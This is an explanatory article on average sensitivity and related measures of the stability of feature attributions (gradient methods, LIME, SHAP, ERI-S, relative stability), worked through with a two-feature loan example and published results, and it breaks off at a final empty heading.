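# Average sensitivity of feature attributions: whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and what averaging explanations changes

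## Feature attributions and the question of their stability

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring each input feature's contribution to it. Lenders, hospitals and model developers use these scores when a model is too complicated to read directly, as most neural networks are. People want the scores to be stable, meaning that similar inputs get similar scores. Average sensitivity measures this as the average distance the scores move when the input changes slightly, so a lower value means a more stable explanation.

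In an invented example, a bank's model rates loan applicants on two features, income and credit history, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The model outputs the lower of the two numbers, and the bank refuses anyone below 5. Ana has 4.0 for income and 4.1 for credit history, while Ben has 4.1 and 4.0, so the model outputs 4.0 for both and the bank refuses them. The bank then runs a standard attribution method to find the reasons, and the method puts all of the weight on income for Ana and all of it on credit history for Ben.

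The model is a function $f$ that turns a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, into an output $f(x)$. Here $d = 2$ and $f(x) = \min(x_1, x_2)$. An attribution is a vector of $d$ scores, one per feature. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) uses the term explanation function for the procedure $g$ that takes a model and an input and returns the attribution $g(f, x)$. The bank's explanation function was the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Near Ana's input, the output rises one point for each point of income and does not change with credit history, so her attribution is (1, 0). Ben's is (0, 1).

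### The common explanation functions

Seven explanation functions recur in research on stability.

- Gradient saliency scores each feature by the slope of the model's output in that feature, often with the sign dropped.
- Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's own value, which turns a rate of change into a rough estimate of the feature's contribution.
- Integrated gradients needs a reference input, or baseline, such as all zeros. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by how far each feature moved, so the scores add up to the change in output.
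- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient backwards through a neural network but throws away negative signals at each rectified linear unit (a component that replaces negative numbers with zero).
- DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation at a reference input, then passes the difference in output back through the network in proportion to those changes.
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, with more weight on the closer copies. The coefficients of the simple model are the scores.
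- SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the change in output when that feature joins a set of other features, averaged over all such sets.

Several of these methods leave a choice to the user. SHAP needs a rule for what the model receives when a feature is absent. LIME needs a definition of "close". *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives LIME's objective as $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $g$ is here the simple model, $L$ is its misfit to $f$ within the locality $\pi_x$, and $\Omega$ penalizes its complexity. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to such choices, which users rarely see. These choices arise even in the two-feature loan model.

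| Explanation function | Ana (4.0, 4.1) | Ben (4.1, 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (4.0, 0) | (0, 4.0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (4.0, 0) | (0, 4.0) |
| Linear fit in the style of LIME, Gaussian samples with a standard deviation of 1 | about (0.53, 0.47) | about (0.47, 0.53) |
| SHAP, absent features set to zero | (2.0, 2.0) | (2.0, 2.0) |

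The three gradient methods swap the reasons completely. SHAP does not move at all: with either feature absent the lower of the two numbers is zero, it takes both features to reach 4.0, and so they split the credit evenly. The linear fit moves only a little, because its samples fall on both sides of the line where income equals credit history. (With samples a hundred times tighter it would behave like the gradient.)

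So it makes little sense to call the loan model's explanations stable or unstable without naming the explanation function. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue the same from chest X-rays. They compared image classifiers' heatmaps before and after further training, scoring the overlap so that 1 is a perfect match. With LayerCAM heatmaps, InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 (0.777 against 0.699), but with Grad-CAM++ it was less stable (0.643 against 0.690). Their experiment changed the model, not the input, so it supports the point about average sensitivity only by analogy.

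### Norms and convex combinations

Putting a number on the gap between Ana's explanation and Ben's takes two steps. Subtracting one attribution from the other gives the difference vector, which for gradient saliency is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). A norm then turns the difference vector into a single length. Three norms are standard:

- The l1 norm adds up the absolute values: 1 + 1 = 2.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares: √2, or about 1.41.
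- The l-infinity norm keeps only the largest absolute value: 1.

Under any norm, doubling a vector doubles its length, and the length of a sum of two vectors never exceeds the sum of their lengths (the triangle inequality). Both properties matter for averaging.

The choice of norm hardly matters with two features, but with many it can reverse which of two changes in an explanation counts as larger. Suppose the scores of 100 pixels each move by 0.1 in one explanation, while a single pixel's score moves by 1 in another. The first change is ten times as large as the second under the l1 norm (10 against 1), equal to it under the l2 norm, and a tenth as large under the l-infinity norm. Units also affect the comparison. Gradient times input gives a difference vector of (−4, 4) for Ben and Ana, four times as long as the one for gradient saliency, but only because it measures contributions while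 the gradient measures slopes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, advise comparing these two kinds of attribution separately.

A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. For two explanation functions, it is $w g_1 + (1 - w) g_2$, with $w$ between 0 and 1, and the result is an aggregate explanation. Mixing gradient times input and SHAP equally gives Ana (3.0, 1.0) and Ben (1.0, 3.0). The l1 distance between their explanations is now 4, compared with 8 for gradient times input alone and 0 for SHAP alone, so the mixture is more stable than gradient times input but less stable than SHAP.

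### Why people want stable explanations

An auditor who compares Ana's and Ben's files sees the same decision with two incompatible reasons. The auditor can't tell from the files whether the model treats the two applicants differently or the explanation function only makes it look that way. This matters to financial supervisors because some of them may come to rely on these tools. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, summarises guidance from the international body of insurance supervisors. Under that guidance, insurers could make the use of a complex model conditional on tools such as Shapley values or LIME. The paper also lists a limitation of such tools, which is that small changes to the input can produce drastically different explanations.

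In medicine, unstable explanations could affect what a doctor does next. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes a hypothetical model that classifies a pathology image as malignant, with a heatmap marking the region that explains the classification. A clinician might investigate that region or choose it for a biopsy. If a visually indistinguishable image, also classified as malignant, produces a heatmap over a quite different region, the clinician has good reason to distrust both heatmaps. Ghorbani and colleagues also warn that someone who can alter the image imperceptibly could draw attention away from the relevant tissue without changing the diagnosis, and a check on diagnoses alone would miss it.

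Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, offer a more theoretical argument. They hold that an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point. If it does, a user can also use it as a simple stand-in for the model to predict outputs on nearby inputs. The point about prediction seems right, and Ana's case shows what goes wrong when the explanation isn't stable. Her attribution of (1, 0) predicts that a full extra point of income would raise her output from 4.0 to 5.0, enough for the loan. The model would give her only 4.1, because the gradient is exact at her position but fails once her income has risen by a tenth of a point and credit history becomes the lower number.

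### Why an explanation should sometimes change

The first half of the argument is easier to dispute. Ana's and Ben's attributions differ because the model responds to them differently: another tenth of a point of income would help Ana but not Ben. SHAP's even split is stable, but it hides this difference. If an attribution is meant to report what the model does at a given input, it should change where the model's behavior changes, and a method that smooths over the change loses information.

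Bhatt and colleagues start from a principle in the philosophy of science that is close to this objection, namely that explanations should vary in proportion to changes in the system they explain. They infer that explanation functions should be insensitive to small changes in the input, especially when the model's output stays the same. But this inference also assumes that a model computes equal outputs in the same way, which is false for the loan model because Ana and Ben get identical outputs from different features.

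Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this difficulty themselves, with the example of an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise that differs from image to image. They ask whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels. It probably should if the user is debugging the model, since the noise did influence the output. If the user wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data, the explanation should include only the features the model uses consistently, and may even need to be more robust than the model itself. This division is reasonable, but the loan applicant has both purposes. She wants to know what the bank's model did, and she also wants advice that still holds after a change of more than a tenth of a point.

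Stability alone is also not enough to show that an attribution is informative. As Yeh and colleagues point out, the least sensitive explanation is a constant one, which returns the same scores for every input and so carries no information about any of them. Ruling it out requires a second criterion, usually faithfulness, which is how well an attribution matches what the model does when features change.

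### How the measure developed

The current measure took about three years to emerge. In a paper released in 2017 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that would alter the explanation as much as possible while keeping the predicted label. They found such changes for several popular explanation methods. They measured the change in the explanation by how far the ranking of the features shifted and how many of the top features dropped out.

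Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed measuring the stability of any explanation function by the largest ratio of change in the attribution to change in the input within a small neighbourhood, a local version of a Lipschitz constant. They estimated it for LIME and SHAP on tabular data and for a wider set of methods on images of handwritten digits. They also found two nearly indistinguishable versions of a dog photograph that had very different gradient saliency maps, although a classifier assigned them the same breed with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307. Overall, methods that alter the input, such as LIME, were less stable than gradient methods. The loan table showed the opposite order, but it used only two features, so that result may not generalise.

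Yeh and colleagues replaced the ratio with the largest change in the explanation, which they called max-sensitivity and could estimate by random sampling. They also measured infidelity, the mean squared error between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change, and reported that moderate smoothing improves both measures in most cases. Bhatt and colleagues then considered average sensitivity alongside the maximum. The average reflects what happens at a typical neighbour, while a single neighbour with a very different explanation can determine the maximum, however rare such neighbours are. They also asked whether a convex combination of explanation functions could lower average sensitivity.

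Regulators and clinicians have since taken up consistency, though they do not always mean the same thing by it. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) asks developers of clinical tools to report on consistency and suggests combining several explainers by majority vote or weighted sum. It defines consistency as identical inputs getting consistent explanations and different methods agreeing, which differs from stability across neighbouring inputs. Public reporting remains thin. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 519 summaries of AI medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found none with evidence on all six of its trust criteria, which include robustness and explainability.

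The closest match to the idea in this literature is *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a research proposal by FDA staff that is not agency guidance. It proposes that evaluators first check whether explanations are consistent across similar inputs. The team tried this with two heatmap methods and a lesion detector on synthetic mammograms, varying the X-ray dose and rotating the images. The detector's accuracy held steady while the similarity between heatmaps fluctuated notably, though one of the examples is a 50-degree rotation, which is not a slight change. They say a good explanation should consistently provide the same information and should change with the model's output, which covers both sides of the dispute over Ana and Ben. They set no threshold for acceptable variation, leaving it to be defined and justified for each application.

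## How average sensitivity is defined

Nobody can set a threshold for acceptable variation before deciding how to measure it. Bhatt and colleagues do this in two steps. They first define the neighbourhood of an input $x$ as

$$\mathcal{N}_r = \{\, z \in \mathcal{D}_x \mid \rho(x, z) \le r,\ f(x) = f(z) \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{D}_x$ is the set of inputs in a dataset. The average sensitivity of an explanation function $g$ at $x$ is then

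$$\mu_A(f, g, r; x) = \int_{z \in \mathcal{N}_r} D\big(g(f, x),\, g(f, z)\big)\, \mathbb{P}_x(z)\, dz.$$

Five choices go into this average:

- The input distance $\rho$ measures how far apart two inputs are. Bhatt and colleagues use the l-infinity norm in their experiments, which puts Ana and Ben 0.1 apart.
- The radius $r$ is the largest distance at which an input still counts as a neighbour. It has to suit the scale of the data. One of their comparisons uses 0.2 for Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and 4 for MIMIC, a dataset of intensive-care records.
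- The condition $f(x) = f(z)$ keeps only neighbours with the same prediction, so a change in the explanation doesn't count against a method if the model's prediction changed too.
- The distribution $\mathbb{P}_x$, centred at $x$, gives each neighbour its weight.
- The distance $D$ compares the two attributions. In the experiments it is the l2 norm of the difference vector.

Suppose an input has two equally weighted neighbours, and an invented explanation function, method A, gives difference vectors of (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4) for them. The average sensitivity is the mean of their l2 lengths, 0.3 and 0.4, which is 0.35. Averaging the vectors first would give (0.15, 0.2), which has a length of only 0.25 because the two vectors point in different directions.

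"Sensitivity" is also the name of an attribution axiom. In Sarpong and Commey's list of axioms, Sensitivity-(a) requires a non-zero score for a feature if changing that feature alone from its baseline changes the prediction. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) warns of another measure, Sensitivity-n, which checks whether the scores of a set of features add up to the matching change in output. In the theory of algorithms, "average sensitivity" can mean how much an algorithm's output changes when a random piece of its input, such as one edge of a graph, is removed.

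### What the definition leaves open

The formula integrates over the neighbourhood, but the neighbourhood is a finite set of data points, so the integral is zero if $\mathbb{P}_x$ is a smooth density. One obvious repair is to sum over the data points instead. Bhatt and colleagues in effect do this in their experiments, where the neighbours are training points within the radius. The other obvious repair is to integrate over every input within the radius, whether or not it is in the dataset. The two can give different answers. Summing uses only real data points, but an unusual applicant may have none nearby. Integrating avoids this problem, but may include combinations of features that never occur.

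The integral is also not divided by the neighbourhood's probability mass. Suppose method A's two neighbours have a probability of 0.25 each, and the other half of the distribution falls on inputs with a different prediction. Taken literally, the formula gives 0.175 instead of 0.35. This makes explanations look most stable close to the model's decision boundary, where the same-prediction condition removes the most neighbours. That is a bad place for the error, since an applicant who narrowly missed a loan is especially likely to want an explanation. The fix is to divide by the mass:

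$$\bar{\mu}_A(x) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{P}_x(\mathcal{N}_r)} \int_{z \in \mathcal{N}_r} D\big(g(f, x),\, g(f, z)\big)\, \mathbb{P}_x(z)\, dz.$$

This is the expected distance given that the neighbour lies in the neighbourhood, and it matches the plain mean in the experiments.

Dividing by the mass also means the measure can fall as the radius grows, if attributions at the more distant neighbours are closer to the original. Without the division, for a fixed $\mathbb{P}_x$, a larger radius can only add non-negative terms. A maximum at a fixed input over a fixed pool of candidates cannot fall either. Bhatt and colleagues report that sensitivity decreased as the radius grew, but they give no reason. One possible reason is that some test points have neighbours only at the larger radius, so the results for different radii cover different points.

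It is unclear what "same prediction" means. Bhatt and colleagues describe $f$ as a classifier, so $f(x) = f(z)$ could mean that both inputs get the same class. But their definition of faithfulness subtracts one output from another, which only makes sense if $f$ returns a numerical score.

The loan model shows how much this matters. Take gradient saliency at Ana's input, (4.0, 4.1), with an l-infinity radius of 0.2 and uniform weights:

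- If neighbours need only the same decision, the neighbourhood is the whole square of inputs within 0.2 of Ana, because the bank refuses everyone in it. Credit history is the lower number in about 28% of the square. There the gradient is (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), a distance of 1.41, so the average sensitivity is about 0.40.
- If neighbours need the same score of 4.0, the neighbourhood shrinks to an L-shaped line that passes through both Ana and Ben. Credit history is the lower number on 40% of its length, and the average sensitivity rises to about 0.57.

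Most models with continuous scores rarely give two data points exactly the same score, so the same-class reading is probably the only practical one.

Later work has mostly avoided the problem by dropping the condition. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers define such properties, defines average sensitivity as an expectation over all inputs under a distribution, such as the uniform one over a ball, so the average is normalised. The formula has no same-prediction condition, although the accompanying text limits it to perturbations to which the model itself is robust. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, defines average sensitivity as max sensitivity with the maximum replaced by a mean over sampled perturbations. This is easy to compute, but a method can get a worse score for correctly reporting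 that the model switched to a different decision for a different reason.

The definition also assumes that $g$ returns the same attribution every time for the same input. Many implementations of LIME and SHAP don't, because they rely on random sampling. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran several methods 50 times on each input and checked how much of the feature ranking stayed stable across runs. With a random forest, SHAP's scores were nearly identical between runs on two of four datasets, while LIME's rankings were less reliable on both. For a method with this kind of noise, average sensitivity would be above zero even if the neighbour were a copy of the original input, so some of the measured sensitivity may come from random sampling rather than the change in input.

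### Max sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate

In symbols, the max sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|z - x\| \le r} \|g(f, z) - g(f, x)\|.$$

For method A this is 0.40. Their neighbourhood is a full ball of inputs, regardless of the prediction, while Bhatt and colleagues take the maximum over the same restricted set of data points they use for the average. Over any one neighbourhood, the normalised average can't exceed the maximum.

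The average can be much lower than the maximum, particularly with many features. Suppose a model has 100 features and the attribution depends on only one of them, changing by ten times as much as that feature does. If the neighbours lie at distance $r$ in random directions, a typical neighbour differs in that feature by only about $0.08r$. The average sensitivity is then about $0.8r$, while the max sensitivity is $10r$. An attacker who searches for the worst direction, as Ghorbani and colleagues did with images, can therefore change the attribution substantially even where average sensitivity is low.

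Subhash and colleagues count the average's resistance to isolated outliers as an advantage. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) reports both the average and the maximum, because a single large deviation can matter in high-stakes settings. The average measures the risk from ordinary noise in the data, while the maximum measures the risk from a rare or deliberate bad case.

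The ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed, the local Lipschitz estimate, is

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{0 < \|z - x\| \le r} \frac{\|g(f, z) - g(f, x)\|}{\|z - x\|}.$$

They also define a version over data points only. They use it for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with categorical features, for which tiny continuous changes make little sense.

The three measures form a chain. At any neighbour, the attribution's movement equals the ratio times the distance to the neighbour. The ratio is at most $\hat{L}(x)$ and the distance is at most $r$, so

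$$\bar{\mu}_A(x) \le \mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) \le r\,\hat{L}(x),$$

provided that all three use the same neighbourhood and norms. Suppose method A's attribution moves by 0.3 at a neighbour 0.1 away and by 0.4 at a neighbour 0.4 away. The ratios are 3 and 1, so $\hat{L} = 3$, and with a radius of 0.4 the chain reads 0.35 ≤ 0.40 ≤ 1.2.

A low Lipschitz estimate therefore guarantees a low maximum and a low average, but the reverse doesn't hold. Ana's income is 0.1 below her credit history. The nearest inputs where credit history is the lower number are about 0.07 away, and the gradient there differs from hers by 1.41, so her estimate is about 20. For an applicant with a gap of 0.001 it is about 2,000, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Max sensitivity stays at 1.41 throughout. Yeh and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz estimate can also grow without limit for gradient explanations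 of networks built from rectified linear units, such as the loan model, which can compute the lower number as $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. They prefer max sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the scores do. But the Lipschitz estimate also reflects how close each applicant is to a jump in the explanation, as the difference between 20 and 2,000 shows.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of their estimate is ideal, and use it only to compare methods. Other researchers have since described a ratio close to 1 as desirable. But measuring the features in different units can change the ratio, so it's hard to see why 1 would be special.

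### Relative stability

Changing the units of the attribution causes a similar problem. If someone multiplies all of method A's scores by ten, its average sensitivity rises from 0.35 to 3.5, although the explanations carry the same information. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, address this by using percentage changes. Write $g(x)$ for $g(f, x)$ and let

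$$N(x, z) = \left\| \frac{g(x) - g(z)}{g(x)} \right\|_p,$$

where the division is separate for each feature and $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a norm such as l1 or l2. Their three measures divide this by three different kinds of change:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_z \frac{N(x, z)}{\max\left( \left\| \frac{x - z}{x} \right\|_p,\ \epsilon \right)}$$

$$\mathrm{RRS}(x) = \max_z \frac{N(x, z)}{\max\left( \left\| \frac{h(x) - h(z)}{h(x)} \right\|_p,\ \epsilon \right)}$$

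$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_z \frac{N(x, z)}{\max\left( \| o(x) - o(z) \|_p,\ \epsilon \right)}$$

Here $z$ ranges over neighbours with the same predicted class, $h$ is the model's internal representation (for example, hidden-layer values), $o$ is its raw output scores, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

Relative input stability (RIS) measures how much the explanation changes for a given change in the input. Relative representation stability (RRS) instead compares the explanation's change with the change in the model's internal representations, and relative output stability (ROS) compares it with the change in the output scores. Agarwal and colleagues argue for RRS and ROS because a model can reach the same class in different ways, and they think an explanation should change when the model's behavior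 does. They illustrate this with a small network trained on points arranged in circles. All the perturbed inputs kept their predicted class, but the representations of some moved far away and came to resemble those of the other class. ROS is for users who have no access to the model's internals.

The distinction is a good one, and Ana and Ben show how large it can be. Take the linear fit in the style of LIME, which gave Ana about (0.53, 0.47) and Ben about (0.47, 0.53), so that $N$ is about 0.17 under the l2 norm:

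- Their inputs differ by about 3.5%, which makes the RIS ratio roughly 5.
- In a network that computes the lower number with two hidden units, $x_1$ and $x_1 - x_2$, the second unit goes from −0.1 for Ana to 0.1 for Ben. That is a change of 200%, so the RRS ratio is only about 0.09.
- Their outputs are equal, so the ROS ratio is 0.17 divided by $\epsilon$. It is 170 if $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and 170,000 if $\epsilon$ is a millionth.

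So the same pair of explanations looks very stable relative to the model's internals and extremely unstable relative to its output, and how unstable depends on an arbitrary constant. RRS also depends on how a network is built, since two networks can compute the same function with different hidden layers.

Percentage changes are also undefined when a score starts at zero. Ana's gradient is (1, 0), so computing the percentage change for credit history means dividing by zero. The constant $\epsilon$ doesn't help, because it only keeps the denominator of the overall ratio from being zero, and this division is in the numerator. Scores close to zero cause a milder problem. A feature whose score goes from 0.001 to 0.011 has changed by 1,000%, which can outweigh a large change in the most important feature. Dividing by the length of the whole attribution instead would avoid most of this. Bhatt and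 colleagues do something similar when they rescale every explanation to length 1 before aggregating.

Agarwal and colleagues also give bounds that link the measures, so that a low ROS would imply a low RRS and a low RRS would imply a low RIS, up to constants. However, their proof replaces the norm of a feature-by-feature quotient with a quotient of norms, which is not valid in general, and its last step for RIS mistakenly inverts one of the constants. The paper reports that none of the bounds failed in its experiments, but the constants shouldn't be used as guarantees.

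Those experiments covered seven explanation functions, including random scores as a control, on three datasets about credit, bail and income. SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable under RRS and ROS. Average sensitivity has no such denominator. It accounts for the model's behavior only through the same-prediction condition, which many people who use it have dropped.

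### ERI-S

A more recent measure turns the average into a score between 0 and 1. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a family of scores called the Explanation Reliability Index, covering small input changes, redundant features, retraining and shifts in the data. ERI-S is the part about small input changes:

$$\Delta_S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)} \big[ d\big(g(x),\, g(x + \delta)\big) \big], \qquad \mathrm{ERI\text{-}S}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta_S(x)}.$$

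Here $\Delta_S$ is average sensitivity with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of a fixed radius, and with no condition on the prediction. If we use method A's two neighbours in place of noisy inputs, its ERI-S is 1/1.35, or about 0.74. At any single input, ERI-S ranks methods by stability in the same order as $\Delta_S$, but gives more stable methods higher scores.

ERI-S lies between 0 and 1, but it depends on the units of the attribution, so its values are not necessarily comparable across methods. Multiplying method A's attributions by ten lowers its ERI-S from 0.74 to 0.22 but leaves its relative stability unchanged.

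Sengupta and colleagues also prove a lower bound, $\mathrm{ERI\text{-}S}(x) \ge 1/(1 + L_E L_f \varepsilon)$, where $L_f$ and $L_E$ are Lipschitz constants of the model and the explanation function, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the noise. However, the theorem assumes that the attribution depends only on the model's output. Gradient saliency violates this assumption even in the loan model, where Ana and Ben have the same output but different attributions. A more useful version in their appendix bounds $\Delta_S$ by the local Lipschitz constant of the explanation function times the average size of the noise, as long as the noise stays in the region where that constant holds.

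### When the measures disagree

We can compare method A with an invented method whose attribution stays the same at the neighbour 0.1 away but changes by 0.6 at the neighbour 0.4 away.

| Measure | Question | Method A | Jumpy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | How far does the attribution move at a typical neighbour? | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Max sensitivity | How far does it move at the worst neighbour? | 0.40 | 0.60 |
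| Local Lipschitz estimate | How far does it move per unit of input change, at worst? | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| ERI-S (higher is more stable) | How stable is it on average, on a scale from 0 to 1? | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The jumpy method is more stable than method A on average, but its largest change is bigger. It still has the lower Lipschitz estimate, because that change happens at the more distant neighbour, while method A's explanation changes by 0.3 when the input changes by only 0.1. All three results are correct. A bank that wants most applicants to get consistent reasons might choose the jumpy method, while a bank that worries about the worst complaint it could receive might choose method A.

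Such reversals also occur with real methods. On Adult, a dataset of census records, Bhatt and colleagues report that gradient times input has a lower average sensitivity than DeepLIFT (0.071 versus 0.074) but a higher max sensitivity (0.086 versus 0.074). The gap between the averages is small and may be noise, so this is weak evidence about the two methods.

Two scores built from the same distances can rank methods differently, depending on when the averaging happens. *MESD* (2026), which compares the quality of explanations across demographic groups, converts the distance at each neighbour to $1/(1 + \text{distance})$ and then averages the results, whereas ERI-S averages the distances first. If the jumpy method's single movement were 0.75 instead of 0.6, its ERI-S would be 0.73, below method A's 0.74. With the order used in *MESD*, it would score 0.79 and method A would still score 0.74.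 The conversion compresses large distances, so one big jump lowers the score less when the conversion comes before the averaging. Similarly, when ERI-S is averaged over a whole dataset, the method with the better mean score may have the worse mean distance.

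## How average sensitivity is measured

To estimate average sensitivity at an input $x$, an evaluator picks $n$ neighbours $z_1, \dots, z_n$, runs the explanation function on each of them, rescales the attributions if necessary, and takes the mean distance from the original attribution:

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(g(f, x),\, g(f, z_i)\big).$$

Rerunning the explanation function takes most of the computation. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, count a million model evaluations for one test of 100 images, with 50 neighbours per image and 200 steps per explanation. Many evaluators therefore use few neighbours, few inputs or both.

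### Choosing the neighbours

The easiest way to get neighbours is to add random noise to the input. Captum, a library of explanation methods for neural networks, by default adds uniform noise between −0.02 and 0.02 to each feature. Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, does the same with a default bound of 0.2. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, these bounds are about 5 and 51 of the 255 brightness steps. For an income in dollars, 0.02 is two cents. Using the same bound for every feature therefore makes sense only if the features have comparable scales.

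Noise can produce impossible applicants, for example by raising someone's monthly income while lowering their annual income. With images, noise also puts nearly all neighbours at about the same distance. Uniform noise of up to $r$ in each of $d$ features has a typical l2 length of $r\sqrt{d/3}$, which varies very little when $d$ is large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so at a radius of 0.1 almost every neighbour is about 22.4 away. The average then covers a thin shell around the image and gives almost no information about closer inputs.

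Bhatt and colleagues used training points as neighbours to avoid unrealistic inputs, and averaged the results over ten random runs. Using training points makes the score less reliable for inputs with only a few neighbours in the data.

A small change is harder to define when features are discrete, because nothing lies between "renter" and "homeowner". Many models store such a category as a separate 0-or-1 column for each option, and noise can turn a homeowner into 1.03 homeowner and 0.03 renter. A decision tree that splits those columns at 0.5 is unaffected by the change, so the explanation looks stable without having been tested. Swapping one category for another, or comparing with a similar real person, is a better test, although the swap may not be a small change.

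Text has the same problem. *DocXEval* represents each token (a word or part of a word) by its embedding, a list of numbers inside the model, and computes attributions on those numbers. Noise added to an embedding can be as small as the evaluator likes, but the result usually matches no actual word. Replacing a word gives a real sentence but can reverse its meaning, as when "approved" becomes "denied". Adding or deleting a word also changes the number of scores, so the evaluator must decide which words correspond before subtracting one attribution from the other. Quantus lists images, tables and time series, but not text, as data its average sensitivity metric supports.

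### Sample means and sample maxima

The sample mean of $n$ distances is an unbiased estimate of average sensitivity for any $n$, because each distance is a random draw from a distribution whose mean is the average sensitivity. The sample maximum never exceeds the true maximum and is usually below it.

Suppose that an attribution moves by 1 at 1% of neighbours and by 0.1 at the rest.

| Measure | True value | Expected result, 10 draws | Expected result, 200 draws |
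|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Max sensitivity | 1 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

A maximum over 10 draws, Captum's default, is therefore not comparable with a maximum over 200. Averages are comparable because they are unbiased, but they can still be inaccurate. With ten draws, the evaluator misses the large change about 90% of the time and gets an average of 0.10, and otherwise gets at least 0.19. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. Converting the average into another score can also reintroduce bias. For example, ERI-S, calculated as 1/(1 + average), is slightly too high on average when there are few draws.

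In *DocXEval*'s tests of 13 explanation methods, average and max sensitivity gave similar rankings. This may be partly because a maximum over a few random draws also mostly reflects typical neighbours.

### Random and adversarial directions

Random draws are especially bad at finding the worst neighbour of an image. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random draw typically has only about 0.26% of its length along any particular direction. If the explanation changes mainly in response to noise in one direction, even the best of 50 draws will usually have less than 1% of its length in that direction. An adversarial search does better because it repeatedly adjusts the noise to make the explanation change more.

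Myana and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a new version of integrated gradients, which they call ERIG. At each step between the baseline and the image, ERIG divides the change in the model's output among the features with the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the slope in feature $i$ and $\tau$ is a setting that makes the weights more even as it rises. IDGI, an earlier method, makes the weights proportional to $g_i^2$.

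The random test used 50 uniform draws per image at a radius of 0.1, on 100 ImageNet photographs. The adversarial test used the same radius and searched for 100 steps from each of three random starts, keeping the predicted class the same. Both tests measured max sensitivity, not average sensitivity. In each cell below, the random result comes first and the adversarial result second.

| Model | Integrated gradients | IDGI | ERIG |
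|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.687, 2.040 | 0.0100, 0.0334 | 0.000086, 0.00013 |
| EfficientNet | 0.346, 1.270 | 0.0040, 0.0254 | 0.000067, 0.00090 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.902, 1.765 | 0.0051, 0.0092 | 0.00010, 0.00091 |
| ViT-Base | 0.468, 1.293 | 0.0093, 0.0369 | 0.00030, 0.00032 |
| EVA-02 | 0.656, 1.166 | 0.0053, 0.0295 | 0.000067, 0.00023 |
| DeiT3 | 0.641, 1.393 | 0.0078, 0.0329 | 0.000039, 0.00014 |

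The adversarial search found a larger change than random noise did in all 18 cases, by a factor of between 1.07 and 13. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but the size of ERIG's advantage did not, although Myana and colleagues conclude that the advantage carries over unchanged. On MobileNetV4, ERIG was about 51 times as stable as IDGI under random noise but 10 times as stable under the adversarial search, while on ResNet101 the gap grew. The true maxima may be higher, because the search can get stuck and because it maximised the change in the attribution's direction, while the table gives the length of the difference vector.

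Random sampling is the right way to estimate average sensitivity, but even if every sampled perturbation changes the explanation only slightly, an attack could still succeed.

### The noise floor

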